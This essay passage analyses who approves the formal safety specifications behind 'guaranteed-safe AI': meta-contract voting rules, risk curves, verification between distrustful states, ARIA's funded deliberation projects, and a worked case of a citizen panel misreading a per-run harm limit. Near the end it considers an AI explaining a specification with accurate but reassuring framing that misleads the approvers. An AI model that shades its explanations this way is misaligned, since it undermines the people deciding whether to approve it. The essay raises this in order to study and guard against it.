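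The other examples are much harder to write. To require contracts to obey local laws, somebody would have to formalise those laws, including the parts that courts still argue about. Basic human values would be at least as difficult to formalise as harm. A meta-contract of this kind is itself a safety specification, so it needs the same drafting, review and approval.

If changing a contract takes 67 votes, any 34 members can block a correction that adds maintenance crews to the grid contract. Requiring only 51 makes corrections easier, but it also makes attacks easier. One possible compromise is to require 67 votes to loosen a contract and only 20 to tighten it. The hardware could require a proof that the new contract is stricter, like the proof that any controller passing draft C also passes draft B. But twenty members could still tighten the contract until no controller satisfied it, and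 a hospital might lose power as a result.

A meta-contract's voting rule can govern every later change, but it can't authorize the meta-contract itself. If a second meta-contract approved the first, somebody must have approved the second. The chain has to start with an authority outside the system, such as a legislature, a treaty or a company. Tegmark and Omohundro write that "enormous work in the social design of contracts is necessary", but they don't say in their discussion of contracts who would approve the first meta-contract.

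Chip makers would be well placed to fill that gap, because they would install the first meta-contract at the factory. If it required their signature for every later change, they would have a permanent veto. The starting rule also matters more here than in ordinary law, because people can break a law they think is illegitimate and argue the case in court, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that makes violations physically impossible.

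### Deliberation, public challenge and distrustful states

In the framework paper, Dalrymple and colleagues define guaranteed-safe AI partly by a specification that encodes society's criteria for risk, which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". The word "ideally" makes deliberation optional, so a system could apparently qualify with criteria that a ministry or standards committee had chosen without consulting the public.

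They do suggest a useful form for the decision, a societal risk curve, which limits how many times a year events of a given size may happen, with lower limits for bigger events. A made-up curve for a power grid might limit accidents that seriously hurt at least one person to one every ten years, and accidents that seriously hurt at least 1,000 people to one every million years. This curve would rule out the disaster with a million victims that draft B allows. If each run lasts a year, that disaster has a yearly probability of one in 100,000, ten times the limit for large accidents. Members of the public can also discuss such a curve without knowing any formal logic.

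One democratic argument for writing down specifications and world models is that people outside the company can then challenge them. Every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. A regulator can do little with a company's general assurance that its AI is well behaved. If the company publishes its formal text, both the regulator and the maintenance crews' union can object to a line that leaves out the crews. The union would still need time to study the text, an expert to read it and some way to force a change.

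Explicit specifications might also help governments that distrust each other. Dalrymple wanted ARIA's tools to become a platform where parties could check that one another's AI systems comply with internationally agreed norms. He suggests in a footnote that even mutually distrusting parties might do this with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. He says the computation they require is substantial but declining. One country could then show another that its system meets an agreed limit without handing over the system. The second country would run its own checker, so it wouldn't have to trust the first country's software.

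A country checking another country's safety proof would have to know that the proof was about the system actually in use. Ammann lists this among the open problems in ARIA's 2026 thesis, along with how to let outsiders check a proof without exposing sensitive information. Both countries also need to accept the same world model. Keeping that model secret would undermine the democratic argument, because citizens can't challenge assumptions they aren't allowed to see. A sensible division would be to publish the specification and world model and keep only the AI system's internals secret.

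Easy verification helps only after governments have agreed on a limit. If one government thinks a controller may harm one person to spare a hundred others and another government doesn't, a better proof system won't resolve their disagreement.

### ARIA's sociotechnical gate

In ARIA's first thesis, Dalrymple warned that his programme, if it succeeded, would produce a recipe for AI systems that provably follow arbitrary specifications, and that those specifications might not reflect the views of everyone they affected. He therefore included a strand called TA2.4, the "Sociotechnical gate", to develop ways for diverse groups to deliberate about acceptable risks and specifications, and to suggest bargaining methods for when they disagreed. The strand also covered go/no-go decisions on every new deployment, release or publication, to make sure that the expected benefits exceeded the risks.

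The go/no-go decision adds a second approval after the proof. A panel that had set a limit on harm could still refuse to let the finished controller run after seeing how it behaves. This resembles drug approval more than Tegmark and Omohundro's chips do. However, Dalrymple's diagram of the gatekeeper workflow omits this decision and shows deployment as soon as the proof checker accepts the proof. It is also unclear from his wording whether the stakeholders would make the decision or only advise those who do.

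Later in 2024, Dalrymple moved this work to the tooling strand and renamed it TA1.4, "Sociotechnical integration". He now saw it as part of the basic toolkit and expected several academic groups to do it openly instead of leaving it to the single organisation that would develop the machine learning. The new description kept the go/no-go decisions but dropped the requirement that benefits exceed risks.

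### How bargaining could choose a controller

In its October 2024 call for TA1.4 proposals, ARIA asked for bargaining methods that could handle "irreconcilable differences" in people's goals and tolerance for risk. One well-known method, from the mathematician John Nash, chooses the option that maximizes the product of each person's gain over what they would get without a deal.

In a hypothetical example, maintenance crews and electricity customers must choose between three controllers. Each group scores each controller by how much better off the group would be with it than with no power.

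| Controller | Crews' gain | Customers' gain | Sum | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| Cautious | 5 | 2 | 7 | 10 |

Adding the gains favours the fast controller, which does little for the crews. Nash's method multiplies the gains, which favours the balanced controller because a very small gain for either group lowers the product.

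The result depends on what happens without a deal. Suppose human operators could run the grid instead, which would be worth 5 to customers and 0 to crews. Compared with that alternative, customers would gain 5 from the fast controller and 1 from the balanced one, and the cautious one would leave them worse off. The products of the customers' and crews' gains are now 5 for fast and 4 for balanced, so Nash's method selects the fast controller, even though both groups value the controllers the same as before.

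Someone therefore has to approve the baseline and the scoring before anyone calculates a fair compromise. The method also needs a list of the participating groups. If the crews aren't on that list, the customers get the fast controller in both versions.

### What ARIA has funded

ARIA offered £3.4 million, about 6 percent of the programme's budget, for first-phase TA1.4 projects lasting up to 18 months. It also asked for ways to find out which societal risk curves people would accept, and for rules to make AI developers take their effects on society into account. It chose six projects.

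| Project | Lead organisation |
| --- | --- |
| Deliberative AI Specifications and Infrastructure | AI & Democracy Foundation |
| Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems | University of Warwick |
| Law-following AI | Institute for Law & AI |
| Field Building for Better Formal Models of Society | Meaning Alignment Institute |
| AI-enabled Governance Models for Advanced AI R&D Organisations | Centre for Future Generations |
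| Privacy-preserving AI Safety Verification | University of Birmingham, with CISPA |

Judging by their titles, the first two projects deal most directly with approval. Deliberation can help people form a view on what risk to accept. Social choice theory, which the Warwick project uses, studies how to combine different views into one decision. The law project may be relevant to meta-contracts, since one of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples would require contracts to obey local laws. The Birmingham project seems closest to the problem of proofs between parties who want to keep secrets.

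ARIA's announcement of the projects doesn't include any findings. Under the call, projects were due to start in March 2025, so those that started on time and ran for the full 18 months would have ended around September 2026. A second phase, worth £1 million, is meant to evaluate how Safeguarded AI systems affect society. ARIA expected to open the call for that phase around late 2026.

The cancellation of the machine-learning strand removed one obvious user of this work. The call had suggested that the new organisation could write decision-making processes from TA1.4 into its bylaws, and that TA1.4 teams could test its proposed governance by looking for ways to defeat it. Other AI developers could still adopt the results, but ARIA can no longer make adoption a condition of that strand's funding.

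### What would people endorse on reflection?

In the 2026 thesis, Ammann keeps deliberation and bargaining in TA1.4 and asks how to make choices about risk legitimate to the people they affect. She also wants institutions to remain accountable and open to challenge after they start using the technology. If TA1.4 succeeds, specifications should reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". Her description of TA1.4 now refers to the institutions that will use verified work, such as a regulator deciding whether to accept a company's safety case, and no longer mentions go/no-go decisions.

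Asking whether people would endorse a specification on reflection is a stricter test than counting votes, because people sometimes agree to things they haven't understood. But nobody can observe what the public would think after ideal reflection, so somebody has to estimate it. A company could lose a vote on its specification and still claim that people would accept it if they thought about it more carefully. It would be safer to require a real vote as well, and to use the reflection test only as a reason to delay or reopen an approval.

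### A panel approves one harm in 10,000 runs

A constructed case shows how approval can fail even when every formal step succeeds. A city asks a panel of residents to set a safety limit for its grid controller. After two weekends of discussion, they approve "at most one serious harm in 10,000 runs". An expert turns this into a formula:

Probability that a run seriously harms at least one person ≤ 1/10,000

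Other experts agree that the formula matches the panel's words. A model finds a proof that the controller satisfies the formula, and the proof checker accepts the proof.

Each run is one decision about where to send power. The controller makes a decision about every nine seconds, or 10,000 times a day.

| Period | Runs | Average number of harmful runs allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One day | 10,000 | 1 |
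| One year | 3.65 million | 365 |
| Ten years | 36.5 million | 3,650 |

The panel has approved a limit that allows an average of one harmful run a day. If the controller is exactly at that limit and the runs are independent, the probability of no serious harm is about 37 percent for a day and about one in 1,100 for a week.

The panel may have imagined that a run lasted a day or a year. If it wanted an average of no more than one harmful run in ten years, the limit should have been one in 36.5 million. The expert reviewers didn't catch this because the formula matches what the panel said. The formula doesn't include the number of runs per day, which the panel needed to understand the limit.

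A limit on the total for the year would be better:

Expected number of harmful runs in a year ≤ 0.1

To prove this, somebody has to state how many runs there will be in a year, and the proof would stop applying if the operator later exceeded that number. Under the original formula, the operator could go from 10,000 to 100,000 runs a day without a new proof or a new vote, and the limit would then allow an average of ten harmful runs a day.

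Even a limit of 365 harmful runs a year might be acceptable if the controller would replace a system that now seriously hurts people 2,000 times a year. The panel would need to see that comparison before voting, and it might still ask why the limit couldn't be lower.

### Who explains the formula to the panel?

Most people entitled to approve a specification can't read one, and even specialists often misread short formulas, so approvers depend on someone else's explanation. Since ARIA envisages AI assistants for reviewers, a panel might get its explanation of an AI-written specification from another model, or from a copy of the model that wrote it.

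An accurate explanation can still mislead. "At least 99.99 percent of runs cause no serious harm" and "This allows an average of one harmful run a day" both accurately describe the panel's limit, but the panel might well approve the limit after the first explanation and reject it after the second. A model might choose the first without being hostile, because it has learned that people like reassuring answers or because the operator asked it to keep things simple.

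A fixed format for explanations would help with this problem, which checking each statement for errors wouldn't solve. The format could require every explanation to give the expected number of harms per year, the largest accident the specification allows and a comparison with the present system. Conventional software could calculate the yearly figure from the formula and the planned number of runs. The maintenance crews' union could also bring its own expert, who would have good reason to look for omissions in the operator's explanation.

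The organisers could test understanding before the vote as well, for example by asking each member how many harmful runs a year the limit allows. If most of the panel answered "less than one", a vote in favour wouldn't be approval of the formula, and the organisers should explain it again before the panel votes.

A test like this covers only the consequences its author has thought of, so it also matters who sits on the panel. A maintenance worker would be the most likely to ask whether the formula counted people like them.
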